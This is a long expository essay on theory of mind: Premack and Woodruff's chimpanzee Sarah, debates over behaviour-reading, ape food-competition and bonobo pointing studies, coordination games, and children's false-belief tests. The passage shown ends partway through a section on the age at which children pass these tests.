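# Theory of mind in apes, children and AI agents, and its use in coordination

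## What theory of mind is and when coordination needs it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use those states to predict or explain what they do. The states include perception (she can see the door), knowledge (she knows the way out), belief (she thinks the key is in the drawer), desire (she wants to leave), intention (she is going to try the window) and emotion (she is frightened). Philosophers and psychologists also call the ability mindreading, mentalizing or folk psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), people use it countless times to predict and explain what others do and to coordinate with them. Research on the ability began with a chimpanzee, moved on to young children and now includes computer programs, among them the language models that work with people and one another.

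Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about those states yields predictions about behaviour. An individual can have such a theory without being able to state it, and the theory can be a poor one. Premack and Woodruff asked only whether the chimpanzee attributes mental states at all, not how accurate or complete its theory might be.

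### Sarah and the films

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had worked on cognitive tasks five days a week for ten years, had learned a simplified visual language and had watched a lot of commercial television. They made four thirty-second films of a man in a cage like hers, struggling to reach some bananas. The bananas hung out of reach overhead in one film and lay outside the bars in the other three. In one of those three they were too far away, in another a box was in the way, and in the last the box was full of cement blocks.

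The trainer played a film, froze its last five seconds, handed Sarah two photographs in a cardboard box and left the room so that he could not influence her choice. Only one photograph showed the man doing something that would solve his problem, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah put the photograph she chose beside the television and rang a bell to call the trainer back. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were among the six trials with the cement-block film.

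Sarah could not have done this by matching objects in the photograph to objects in the film, because the same objects appeared in all of them. In further films, which did not involve food, an actor struggled to get out of a locked cage, shivered beside a dead heater, tried to play an unplugged phonograph or tried to wash a floor with a hose not properly attached to the tap. Sarah paired each film with the right photograph, and when the photographs were more alike (an intact, a twisted or a broken key), she made one error in twelve.

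Premack and Woodruff thought the best explanation was that Sarah attributed to the man both a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it. They considered two alternatives. The first was association. Sarah had reached for things and climbed on things all her life, so she might simply have picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. They admitted that the first experiment could not exclude this. The second, which they called empathy, was that Sarah chose what she herself would do in the man's place. They offered evidence against empathy from a test with two actors, her favourite trainer, Keith, and an acquaintance she did not care for, whom they called Bill. She picked the good outcome for Keith eight times out of eight, but for Bill only twice out of eight, mostly choosing outcomes in which he fell over the box or had some other mishap.

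This result weakens the main claim about as much as it supports it. If Sarah was choosing what she would like to see happen to Bill, she may not have been predicting anybody's behaviour in the earlier tests either. The evidence that she attributed knowledge, and not just purpose, is even weaker. When Premack and Woodruff showed her a four-year-old girl and a woman facing the same six tasks, she chose the successful outcome equally often for both. They pointed out that the tasks were probably too easy to reveal a difference, since children of four and a half can do them all. That is a fair explanation, but it leaves no support for the claim that she attributed knowledge. All the evidence also comes from one unusually well-trained animal.

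### What a convincing test would need

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in the same journal with *Beliefs about Beliefs* (Dennett, 1978). His argument became the most influential idea to come out of the exchange, and *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) restates it with an example. Suppose an observer knows that there is chocolate in a basket and watches someone search for food. The observer may expect the searcher to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the searcher thinks. But if somebody has moved the chocolate behind the searcher's back, an observer who considers only where the chocolate is will predict the new place, while one who considers the searcher's belief will predict the old one. A test of whether the observer is reasoning about beliefs therefore needs a searcher with a false belief, one that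 does not match reality.

Sarah's films had nothing like this, because the correct photograph showed both what the man would do if he understood his situation and what would actually get him the bananas. A convincing test also has to use a situation that is new to the animal, since an animal that has often watched people go back to where they left something can predict the next return from memory.

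Dennett wanted a natural test of theory of mind, preferably one without words. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016), in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*, recount his example of a Punch and Judy show. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children in the audience have just seen her creep out, and they squeal "in anticipatory delight". Their reaction makes little sense unless they understand that Punch is wrong. Psychologists soon based the false-belief test for children on this idea, though they mostly relied on asking questions.

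In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978), a second philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, challenged the interpretation of Sarah's choices by asking what she thought her task was. Predicting what the actor would do and expressing a preference call for different photographs, and nobody could tell her which task the experimenters wanted her to do. Bennett also denied that an observer can read purposes from behaviour without assuming anything about beliefs. To infer that a man jumping beneath some bananas wants them, we must assume he sees them there. If Bennett is right, Premack and Woodruff's "empathy", which grants the animal a grasp of purposes and nothing else, is not a stable intermediate position.

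### Theories, simulations and behaviour-reading

Philosophers have mostly argued over two accounts of how a mind might get from what it observes to a prediction about someone else. On the first, called theory-theory, people have general knowledge about minds, much of it tacit, and apply it to make predictions about a particular person. They know, for example, that people who want something go where they think it is, and that people who were out of the room did not see what happened there. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) compares the child on this account to a scientist who forms hypotheses about people and checks them against experience, but objects that storing so many theories would be wasteful.

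In simulation theory, the predictor takes on the other person's beliefs and desires in imagination, lets her own decision-making run on them, and attributes the result to the other person. She needs little general information about what makes people tick because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "We just do the ticking for them." The method works best on people like oneself. A strong chess player who simulates a beginner has to allow for the difference in skill, and knowing how much to allow looks a lot like having a theory. Premack and Woodruff noted in a footnote that to choose as a three-year-old would, one must already know what three-year-olds know. The psychologist Josef Perner saw a consensus forming around a mix of simulation and theory. His *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* describes simulation as virtually necessary for some cases and contested,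 if not impossible, for others.

Both accounts assume that the predictor is thinking about a mind. Behaviour-reading is the rival to both. A behaviour-reader predicts others' actions from learned links between visible cues and actions, without attributing mental states. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, gives an example in which theory of mind and behaviour-reading lead to the same prediction. A chimpanzee, Al, watches another, Bert, near a predator. It is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing stands between him and the predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he infers from these conditions that Bert sees the predator, and expects him to run for that reason. If Al is a behaviour-reader, he predicts this directly from the conditions, without inferring what Bert sees.

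Building on this, Povinelli and Vonk propose in *Chimpanzee minds* that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already form abstractions about behaviour, and that humans may later have added a second system that represents the same behaviour in terms of minds. Humans would still use the older system, so a human and an ape could behave alike in an experiment while only the human thought about minds. Povinelli (2020) goes further in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?*, arguing that any thought about mental states depends on representations of observable objects and events, that those representations are enough to explain all the current results, and that the usual experiments on animals are therefore bound to fail.

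Bennett had anticipated the objection in 1978, when he asked why Sarah could not have reached her predictions by "purely behavioural computations". He answered that a behaviour-reader needs a separate rule for every way someone might come to know something, such as looking, hearing or being told by a friend, while a mindreader needs only the idea that he knows, which links all these causes to all their effects. So the experimenter should vary what the other party has seen of the situation, for instance by turning a key while he is looking away, until the behavioural rules become implausibly complicated. Such tests cannot rule out behaviour-reading, since one more rule can always cover one more result. But they do make mindreading the more plausible explanation when an animal copes with many new cases at the first attempt, a conclusion Povinelli does not accept.

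*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes an intermediate kind of mind, which can track what others perceive, know and believe, including false beliefs, within limits and without representing those states as such. Most of the time, this may be enough to work with a partner.

### When the best choice depends on the partner

Bennett's commentary ended by suggesting that experimenters give the chimpanzee a coordination problem with a partner who plainly shares her aims. What she did to get her own reward would then show what she predicted her partner would do, and nobody would have to guess what she thought the task was. Bennett took the idea of a coordination problem from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work on convention.

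In a coordination problem, the parties share interests, several joint outcomes are good, and each party's best choice depends on what the other does. For example, two hunters, Ana and Ben, must each decide before dawn, without contact, whether to go to the valley for a joint hunt or hunt alone near home. If both go to the valley, each gets 4. A hunter who stays near home gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes to the valley alone gets 0.

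| | Ben joins | Ben hunts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana joins** | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana 0, Ben 3 |
| **Ana hunts alone** | Ana 3, Ben 0 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Ana's best response is the action with the highest average payoff, given what she expects Ben to do. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that Ben joins the hunt. Joining gives her 4 if Ben joins and 0 otherwise, so its average payoff is 4*p*. Hunting alone gives her 3, so joining is better when 4*p* > 3, that is, when *p* exceeds 3/4. If she thinks Ben has a 90% chance of joining, her average payoff from joining is 3.6, and she should join. At 70% it is 2.8, and she should hunt alone, even though she still thinks Ben will probably join. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If hunting alone gave her only 1, she should join whenever *p* exceeds 1/4.

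Both hunters prefer the joint hunt to every other outcome in the table, but they may still not hunt together. If each expects the other to stay near home, each does best by staying near home too.

Ben makes the same calculation and joins only if he thinks the chance of Ana joining is above 3/4. To predict what he will do, Ana may therefore have to consider what he expects of her. The depth of this nested reasoning about minds is called the order of theory of mind. Ana's thought "Ben thinks the herd has gone" is first order. Her thought "Ben thinks that I think the herd has gone" is second order, and if she is right, Ben may stay at home even though he knows the herd is still there. The nesting can go on indefinitely, but Premack and Woodruff reckoned that about four steps are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

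### Where the estimate comes from

Ana can use theory of mind to estimate *p*, reasoning that Ben wants meat, knows the herd is in the valley and believes she is reliable. But she also has simpler methods that don't require thinking about his mind. If Ben has joined on eighteen of the last twenty mornings, she can put *p* at nine in ten from that record alone. She can also learn by trial and error, without estimating *p* at all. She tries both options for a season, finds that the valley has brought her more on average, and keeps going there.

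People can also coordinate by convention, a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem that works because others follow it, such as driving on the right. If everyone in the district hunts together on the first dry day after rain, a newcomer only has to learn the rule. Ben can also say the evening before that he is coming. Understanding him may well involve some thought about his intentions, but a listener who has only learned that those words usually come before Ben's arrival will also be in the valley at dawn.

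Successful coordination alone therefore does not prove theory of mind, and failure does not prove its absence. Suppose Ana correctly judges that Ben doubts her, so she stays near home. Both hunters end up with 3 instead of 4. She can also predict well but choose badly. If she correctly puts Ben's chance of joining at six in ten but goes to the valley anyway out of optimism, she averages 2.4 when she could have had 3. Predicting what a partner will do and acting well on that prediction are different skills, so a test of one does not test the other.

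Theory of mind is useful when people can't coordinate by relying on past behavior, agreed rules or conversation. Suppose the hunters have agreed to meet at the old oak instead of the ford if the river rises. It rises overnight, and Ana knows that Ben, who slept on the far side of the hill, can't find out. Under the agreement she should go to the oak, but Ben will be at the ford, so her best response is to go there too if she can still reach it safely. The two of them have never faced this situation before, so she can't work out where he will be from past experience and has to keep track of what he doesn't know.

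## What apes understand about another's knowledge and ignorance

Ana works out that Ben cannot know about the flood because she understands that people know about events they have seen and are often unaware of those they missed. Until about 2000, most experiments suggested that chimpanzees do not understand even this.

Captive chimpanzees beg from people with a gesture. The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy used this habit to test whether the apes understand that a person has to see the gesture for it to work. *What young chimpanzees know about seeing* (1996) reports fifteen studies of chimpanzees and preschool children, with six or seven apes of almost the same age in each. A chimpanzee could beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see. The apes usually begged from the person facing them when the other had turned her back, but they begged from either person when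 one had a bucket over her head.

Chimpanzees did no better in tests of whether they understand what others know. In 1990 Povinelli and two colleagues let chimpanzees ask for food from a person who had watched someone hide it or from a person who had not. Hare, Call and Tomasello point out in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001) that the apes' preference for the person who had watched developed only over scores of trials, with feedback after each. In that many trials, they could have learned to use watching as a cue without understanding that it gives a person knowledge. A second group of chimpanzees did not show the preference at all. Boesch (2020) objects that Povinelli's work rests on seven captive orphans, most of them raised by hand, who may not represent their species.

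### Competing for hidden food

Hare and his colleagues thought the begging tests were a poor way to find out what chimpanzees understand. In those tests a person cooperates with a chimpanzee over food that one of them could keep, but chimpanzees normally compete with one another for such food. So in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* ("conspecifics" are members of the same species), Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food.

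The two apes waited on opposite sides of a middle room. With the doors raised a little, each could watch a person put down two pieces of food and could see the other ape looking in. Then the doors opened. The dominant ape usually took all the food it could see, but in some trials a small barrier hid one piece from its side. Across five experiments, the subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the piece both could see. To rule out that they were just avoiding whatever the dominant walked towards, the experimenters gave the subordinates a small head start, so they had to choose before the dominant came in. On some trials, the dominant's door stayed shut until the subordinate had chosen. The subordinates also did not treat a transparent barrier as a hiding place.

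Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli repeated the work in 2002 with a different result. Their subordinates did get more of the hidden food, but this proves little, since a dominant that eats the visible piece leaves the other one behind. The subordinates did not consistently go to the hidden piece first, and those that tended to go there first did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (2008), attribute the different result to the small testing area, which changed the competition. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007), tested new chimpanzees with more space and found the preference for the hidden piece again. Call and Tomasello had helped to run the original study, so this was not an independent confirmation, and the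 result holds under fairly narrow conditions, since it depends so much on the size of the testing area.

In these experiments a subordinate could go by what the dominant saw at that moment. To test whether subordinates also take account of what a dominant saw earlier, Hare and colleagues in 2001 hid a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth barriers, out of the dominant's sight. The subordinate always watched the hiding and could see whether the dominant's door was open. In one condition the dominant watched too. In another its door stayed shut, which left it uninformed. In a third the dominant watched the hiding, but the experimenter moved the fruit behind the other barrier after the door closed, which left the dominant misinformed. In a control for the third condition, the dominant watched the move as well. When the subordinate chose, she always faced the same scene,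 with two barriers, a piece of fruit on her side of one of them, and a closed door opposite.

Eight of the nine subordinates got more food when competing against uninformed dominants than against informed ones, and the ninth did equally well against both. The results split the same way when the dominant was misinformed. Performance did not change over four sessions, so the apes were probably not learning a cue. When the dominant had seen the food being hidden, a subordinate would sometimes stay in her cage for the full thirty seconds, staring at the closed door.

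The subordinate still went for the fruit when a misinformed dominant had looked in, so seeing a dominant look in does not by itself explain her fear. In a second experiment, a dominant watched the food being hidden, and during a ninety-second delay the experimenters either left that dominant in place or swapped it for another that had been out of the area. Seven of eight subordinates got more food against the newcomer, so they had kept track of which dominant had seen the food hidden. The eighth showed no difference.

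In a third experiment, the dominant had seen the position of only one of two pieces of fruit, but the subordinates showed no preference between them. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the set-up. Many dominants had learned to follow the subordinate to whichever barrier she approached, which they did in 34% of trials, so it hardly mattered what they had seen. That explanation is reasonable, but this was also the only one of the three experiments in which a subordinate had to choose between two pieces based on what the dominant knew, instead of deciding whether to go at all.

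Hare and his colleagues offered a modest explanation of the successes. The subordinate may act as if her rival were still looking at the scene it saw earlier. She would then know that others can see things, and that this affects what they do later, without imagining how the scene looks to them.

### A rule about looking

Povinelli and his colleague Jennifer Vonk thought that even this reading was too generous. A chimpanzee could have learned to avoid food that a dominant has turned towards in its current location. This rule accounts for the 2001 results. Uninformed dominants and newcomers had never turned towards the fruit, and misinformed dominants had turned towards it only in a different place. In each case, a subordinate following the rule could go ahead without thinking about what the dominant knew.

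Kaminski and colleagues designed a game in which an ape following Povinelli and Vonk's rule would choose differently from one that understood what its competitor knew. Two chimpanzees sat on opposite sides of a sliding table with three cups. The experimenter hid food under two of the cups. The subject saw both pieces being hidden, while her competitor saw only one. The two then took turns to choose, and neither could see the other's first choice. If the subject chose second, her competitor had probably already taken the piece it knew about, so she should choose the other. If she chose first, both pieces were still there and she had no reason to avoid either. An ape following the rule would avoid the piece the competitor had seen, whether she chose first or second.

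Ten chimpanzees made 120 choices in each position:

| | Piece the competitor had seen | Piece only the subject had seen | Empty cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject chose first** | 58 | 57 | 5 |
| **Subject chose second** | 43 | 62 | 15 |

The pattern fits an understanding of what others know, and eight of the ten apes made the right choice on their first trial in second position. But the effect is small. When choices of the empty cup are excluded, the apes took the piece their competitor had not seen 59% of the time when they chose second and 50% when they chose first. Kaminski and colleagues attribute the small effect to the demands of the game, because the apes had to remember where everything was and resist reaching for a piece of food they knew about. In a further control, the subject chose first while the competitor watched, and she still did not avoid the piece the competitor had seen.

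Adults who played the game with tokens used a better strategy on the first turn, taking the token their competitor knew about and leaving the safe one for later. Chimpanzees did not do this, and six-year-old children did so only after some practice. An ape may therefore correctly predict what her competitor will do but not use that prediction to her best advantage.

Povinelli and Vonk could still add a rule to cover this result. In their 2008 review, Call and Tomasello replied by stressing that the evidence comes from many different tasks, much as Bennett had appealed to variety thirty years earlier. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) lists some of this evidence: chimpanzees conceal their approach to food from competitors, take indirect routes to deceive them, and manipulate what the competitors can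 see.

Heyes proposed a stricter test in 1998. A chimpanzee first learns, by wearing them, that she can see through one pair of goggles but not through another that differs only in colour. She then chooses which of two people to beg from, each wearing one of the pairs. She has never seen anyone else wear the goggles, so she cannot choose correctly by following a rule about other people's behaviour. Penn and Povinelli tried a version with buckets that had see-through or opaque visors, and the chimpanzees failed. This is some evidence against the richer view, although the task again relied on begging from people, which chimpanzees do poorly even in easier cases.

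Chimpanzees can also fail tasks that a simple behavioural rule would solve. Rapport Munro and colleagues had fifteen chimpanzees chase prey through a virtual world on a touchscreen. In the first experiment, a virtual gorilla always went for dogs and ignored rabbits, and a virtual elephant did the reverse. After long training, the apes had to choose between a dog and a rabbit with one of these rivals present. They did no better than chance, even though they only needed a rule about behaviour, such as "the gorilla goes for dogs". This failure limits what we should expect of chimpanzees, whether they understand others' minds or only learn rules about behaviour.

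### Knowing, but not believing

In a second study, Kaminski and colleagues asked whether chimpanzees also take into account that a rival may be wrong about where food is. The experimenter put a piece of banana under one of three cups while two chimpanzees, the subject and a competitor, watched. She then either lifted the banana and put it back or moved it to another cup, sometimes while the competitor watched and sometimes while the competitor couldn't see. The competitor chose a cup first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then pick a cup, hoping the banana was still there, or settle for a piece of apple that was always available.

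If the competitor had missed the experimenter putting the banana back in the same cup, it still had a true belief about where the banana was and would probably have taken it. If it had missed the experimenter moving the banana to the other cup, it had a false belief and would have looked in the wrong one. Six-year-old children went for the better prize more often after an unseen move than after an unseen return. The eight chimpanzees did not make this distinction and went for the banana more often whenever the competitor had missed the last step. They seem to have tracked whether the competitor had seen that step, but not where it would look. Later studies, most of which measured where apes look, have found signs that apes do follow others' false beliefs.

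Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed in 2016 that primates keep track of even less than this. On their account, a monkey or ape represents only "awareness relations", which link another individual to things that the observer takes to be true. For example, she can represent that her rival is aware of the fruit behind the left barrier. If her rival did not see the fruit, she represents no such link, but she does not represent the rival as ignorant either. She can therefore predict what an aware rival will do but makes no prediction about an unaware one.

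Most tests cannot distinguish the two because they only check predictions about knowledge. In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025), for example, 95 macaque monkeys saw a person watch a piece of fruit move into a box. She then reached either into that box or into an empty one. If the monkeys expected her to act on what she had seen, they should have looked longer when she reached into the empty box. Both species of macaque did so to a similar degree. A monkey can do this with awareness relations alone. The food competitions have the same weakness, since a subordinate only has to stay away from food her rival is aware of.

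### Bonobos that point for a partner

An ape who helps a partner because the partner doesn't know something would be better evidence. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested this with three male bonobos, Nyota (aged 25), Kanzi (43) and Teco (13). Each sat across a table from a human partner, with three upturned cups between them. A second person hid food under one of the cups while the bonobo watched. The bonobo got the food if the partner found it, so the task was a simple coordination problem.

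The bonobos first went through four sessions of twelve familiarisation trials, in which the partner saw where the food went and then uncovered it, either at once or after five seconds. From this they could learn that he would always help if he knew where it was. They then had eight test sessions of fifteen trials each. In each session, nine trials repeated the familiarisation procedure, and in the other six a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the food went in. The barrier was opaque in three of these six trials (ignorance trials) and had a window in the other three (knowledge trials), so each bonobo completed 24 trials of each kind. In both conditions, after the second person removed the barrier, the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and said, "Hmm, where is the [item]?"

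The bonobos pointed more often when the partner had been unable to see. Their odds of pointing on a knowledge trial were 0.29 times their odds on an ignorance trial (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). For example, a bonobo who pointed on 60% of ignorance trials would point on about 30% of knowledge trials. They were also about a second and a half faster on ignorance trials, but this measure is not independent of the first, because Townrow and Krupenye counted a trial without pointing as the full ten seconds. When the bonobos pointed, they chose the right cup more often than chance in both conditions. In a control run only with Nyota, he pointed more for an ignorant partner than for an empty chair, so he was not just reaching for the food.

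The three bonobos in this study were unusual. *Bonobos tend to behave optimistically after hearing laughter* notes that all three had experience with lexigrams, a keyboard of symbols that stand for words, and *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* cites earlier reports of Kanzi and Nyota pointing to inform people. The study can show that bonobos are capable of this kind of help, but not how common the ability is, because it tested only three males who had lived around people all their lives.

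### Ignorance, or no idea

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos pointed to change what their partner did, but argue that the bonobos need not have thought of him as ignorant. They ask the reader to imagine being chained up in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window, when a stranger walks past. The prisoner doesn't know what the stranger knows, but bangs on the window and points at the key because the stranger might not help otherwise.

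With the three cups, if the bonobo represents his partner as knowing where the food is, he expects the partner to choose the right cup, and pointing adds nothing. If he represents his partner as ignorant, he expects a guess with a one-in-three chance of success, and pointing improves the odds. If he has no idea what his partner thinks, he has no prediction, but pointing still makes the right cup more likely. A bonobo who represents his partner's ignorance and one who has no idea what an ignorant partner thinks would both point on ignorance trials and not on knowledge trials, so the data cannot distinguish them.

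Apes might recognize that someone is ignorant, or they might simply have no view about what he knows. To distinguish these possibilities, Royka and Santos suggest testing whether apes expect someone who doesn't know where the food is to search for information, and whether they are surprised if he finds it on his first try among fifty hiding places. An ape with no view about his knowledge would have no reason to be surprised.

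Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, answer that their result may already contain such a prediction, with the bonobo pointing because he expects his partner to fail. They add that other studies find apes tracking beliefs that differ from reality, so it would be less surprising if apes represented ignorance too. But they concede that their experiment cannot completely rule out the alternative, and they support the proposed tests. Royka and Santos are right that the experiment leaves the alternative open, but this matters less for coordination. On both accounts, the bonobo distinguishes a partner who has the information from one he cannot count on to have it, and he informs the second. The accounts would differ in practice only where a good choice depends on what an ignorant partner will do next, such as ask a question.

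In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) raises the broader objection that the bonobos may not have needed to consider either their partner's knowledge or their partner's ignorance. During familiarisation, they learned that they got the food without pointing whenever the partner had watched it go under the cup. Knowledge trials looked almost the same, so they may have kept waiting without pointing. On ignorance trials, waiting got them the food only a third of the time, and they may have learned long before the study that pointing at food tends to get it.

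In the original paper, Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning over the test sessions, which counts against the idea that the bonobos discovered during the test what happened if they didn't point. They also stress that the bonobos pointed little during familiarisation, so they were not merely suppressing a habit of pointing when their partner was knowledgeable. But that doesn't answer Tauzin, who thinks familiarisation is what lowered the rate. A bonobo that had learned there was no need to point if the partner was watching would have produced the same results by following a rule about visible behaviour. A much better check would be a version of Heyes's goggles test, with a barrier that the ape knows is see-through only from its own experience.

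Tauzin prefers a task he and his colleagues used earlier, in which apes and human infants had to change how they pointed to indicate an object, without practice. Both managed it, but only the infants adjusted their pointing to give more relevant information to someone ignorant or mistaken. Townrow and Krupenye think such tasks underestimate apes, who are used to experimenters who already know where the food is and only need to see a clear point. They may be right, but the familiarisation that shows apes the setting is cooperative also gives them a chance to learn the rule. For now, the bonobo study is good evidence that apes inform a partner who needs information, but weaker evidence that they do so by thinking about what he knows.

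### Working together

Wild chimpanzees seem to make a similar adjustment with one another. Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2012) found that chimpanzees near a snake gave more warning calls when the groupmates present did not know about it. In *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, Sauciuc and Persson (2023) interpret the calls as showing a cooperative intention, because they help the hearers and not the caller. The field study does not rule out simpler explanations, since a groupmate who hasn't noticed a snake behaves differently from one who has, and the caller might respond to that behaviour or just be more agitated by it. Townrow and Krupenye designed their barrier to remove both possibilities.

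Sebastian Grueneisen and colleagues reported in 2017 that chimpanzees and bonobos adjusted how visible their actions were depending on whether they faced a cooperative partner or a competitor, which made it easier to coordinate with the partner. The task did not involve communication, and the study did not isolate theory of mind as the cause. The apes might instead have learned how their visibility affects cooperators and competitors.

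Chimpanzees find it harder to take information from a partner. They have mostly failed to use a person's pointing to find food, and some researchers concluded that they do not understand that anyone would want to help. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026) suspected that the apes were not paying attention. They gave nine chimpanzees a key to open one of two boxes, one of which contained tools for a task they would then do with a human partner. When the experimenter only pointed and gazed at the correct box, the apes chose it on 53% of trials, about chance. When the experimenter also called the ape's name and made chimpanzee food grunts, they chose correctly on 73%. With gaze and grunts but no pointing or name-calling, they chose correctly on 46%, so the grunts alone were not enough. Inattention seems to explain much of the earlier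 failure, but the results do not prove that the chimpanzees understood why the person was pointing.

Apes can also solve coordination problems without much communication. Researchers have tested pairs of chimpanzees on games with the structure of Ana and Ben's hunt. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, Warren, McEwen and Call (2025) summarise the results as showing that pairs tend to opt out if they must communicate to get started, but succeed when one can go first and the other follow. The follower doesn't have to estimate the chance that her partner will join, because she can see that he already has.

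Warren and her colleagues then asked whether a chimpanzee who works with a partner forms any idea of the partner's role. Ten chimpanzees learned to get a grape from a small see-saw. When the see-saw was tipped, the grape rolled onto a strip of paper, which the chimpanzee then pulled. A human partner tipped the see-saw by hand for five of the chimpanzees, while a falling lever tipped it for the other five as the experimenter looked away. After 100 trials this help stopped, and the chimpanzees had twelve trials in which they could reach the see-saw and tip it themselves. If those with a human partner had represented the partner's role alongside their own, they should have found it easier than the others to take over the tipping.

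The two groups succeeded about equally often, and three chimpanzees in each got the grape at least once. Two of the apes who had worked with a person, Velu and Frek, copied her action and pressed the see-saw down by hand, each on six trials. None of the apes in the lever group did this, instead using the paper as a lever or, in one case, a stick. The difference in method is statistically significant, but it rests on two individuals, and Warren and colleagues warn that it may reflect only differences between those animals. A human hand may also have drawn attention to the right spot on the see-saw better than a falling piece of wood did.

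The chimpanzees' requests for help don't suggest a clear grasp of the partner's role either. They gestured or called to the experimenter a little over twice per trial, whether or not she had ever been their partner. If they had understood her role, they should have asked before pulling out the paper, while she could still tip the see-saw. But they made about 30% more requests afterwards, when tipping it could no longer get them the grape.

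## The false-belief test and what children understand by age five

In the experiment by Kaminski and colleagues, six-year-old children took account of a rival's mistaken belief about hidden food, but chimpanzees did not. By then psychologists had been testing children on false beliefs for twenty-five years. In *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983), which shares its title with Dennett's commentary, Wimmer and Perner turned his proposal into a short story followed by a question.

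In the story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks where he will look for his chocolate. The right answer is the cupboard. Experimenters usually add two control questions, asking where Maxi first put the chocolate and where it is now. A child who gets these wrong may not have followed the story, so researchers often leave her out of the results.

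Wimmer and Perner told two stories of this kind to children aged three to nine. None of the three- to four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. A child guessing between the two places would get both right one time in four, so the youngest were not guessing. Poor memory does not explain much of the failure, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases.

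Later in the stories, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to keep a rival away from it. Because he was wrong about where it was, his honest advice would send the friend to the empty place, and his lie would send the rival to the object. Children who had correctly said where he would search also worked this out 85% of the time, whatever their age.

To answer the question about Maxi, a child has to keep track of both where the chocolate is and where Maxi thinks it is. When his mother moves it from the cupboard to the drawer, the child must update her own belief but not the one she attributes to Maxi. She then has to predict what he will do from a belief she knows is false. A child who kept track of only one location, and updated it after the move, would expect Maxi to look in the drawer. If she didn't update it, she would be right about Maxi but would fail the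 control question about where the chocolate is now.

*Mental files theory of mind* (Huemer, Perner and Leahy, 2017) describes this as a filing system. The child has one file on the chocolate with her own information and another with Maxi's. She links the two so that she knows they concern the same object, but the link must not transfer everything in her file to his.

### Sally, Anne and autism

In 1985 the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out a simpler story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Bloom and German call this the standard version of the test. Sally hides a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

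Baron-Cohen and his colleagues wanted to know whether autistic children find other people difficult because they have trouble thinking about minds. They tested 61 children:

| Group | Children | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Autistic children** | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| **Children with Down syndrome** | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| **Children with neither condition** | 27 | 23 (85%) |

The children with Down syndrome did as well as those with neither condition, so a general learning delay does not explain the autistic children's scores well. The result was the first evidence for the hypothesis that autism impairs the ability to understand people in terms of their mental states.

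Four of the twenty autistic children passed, and some have passed in every later study of this kind, so the study does not show that autistic people have no theory of mind. In 2007 the psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg reported growing doubt about the hypothesis. A child can also fail for reasons that have little to do with belief. Bloom and German point out that the child has to follow two characters, work out what Sally could not have seen, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. The comparison with children with Down syndrome does not rule out a more specific difficulty with language or attention.

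Some researchers also suspect that the tests are unfair to autistic people. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, cite the argument that these tests ask autistic people to take the perspective of non-autistic people, when they might do better with other autistic people. Simulation theory would predict that people do better with others like themselves.

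### What changes between three and five

By the late 1990s, some experimenters had found three-year-olds who passed the false-belief test, and others doubted there was any sharp change with age. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies from 77 reports. The studies included 591 conditions, each with one group of children doing one version of the task. The main analysis used the 362 best-controlled conditions in which children judged someone else's belief.

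The analysis relates a child's age to the odds of a right answer, which are the probability *p* of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

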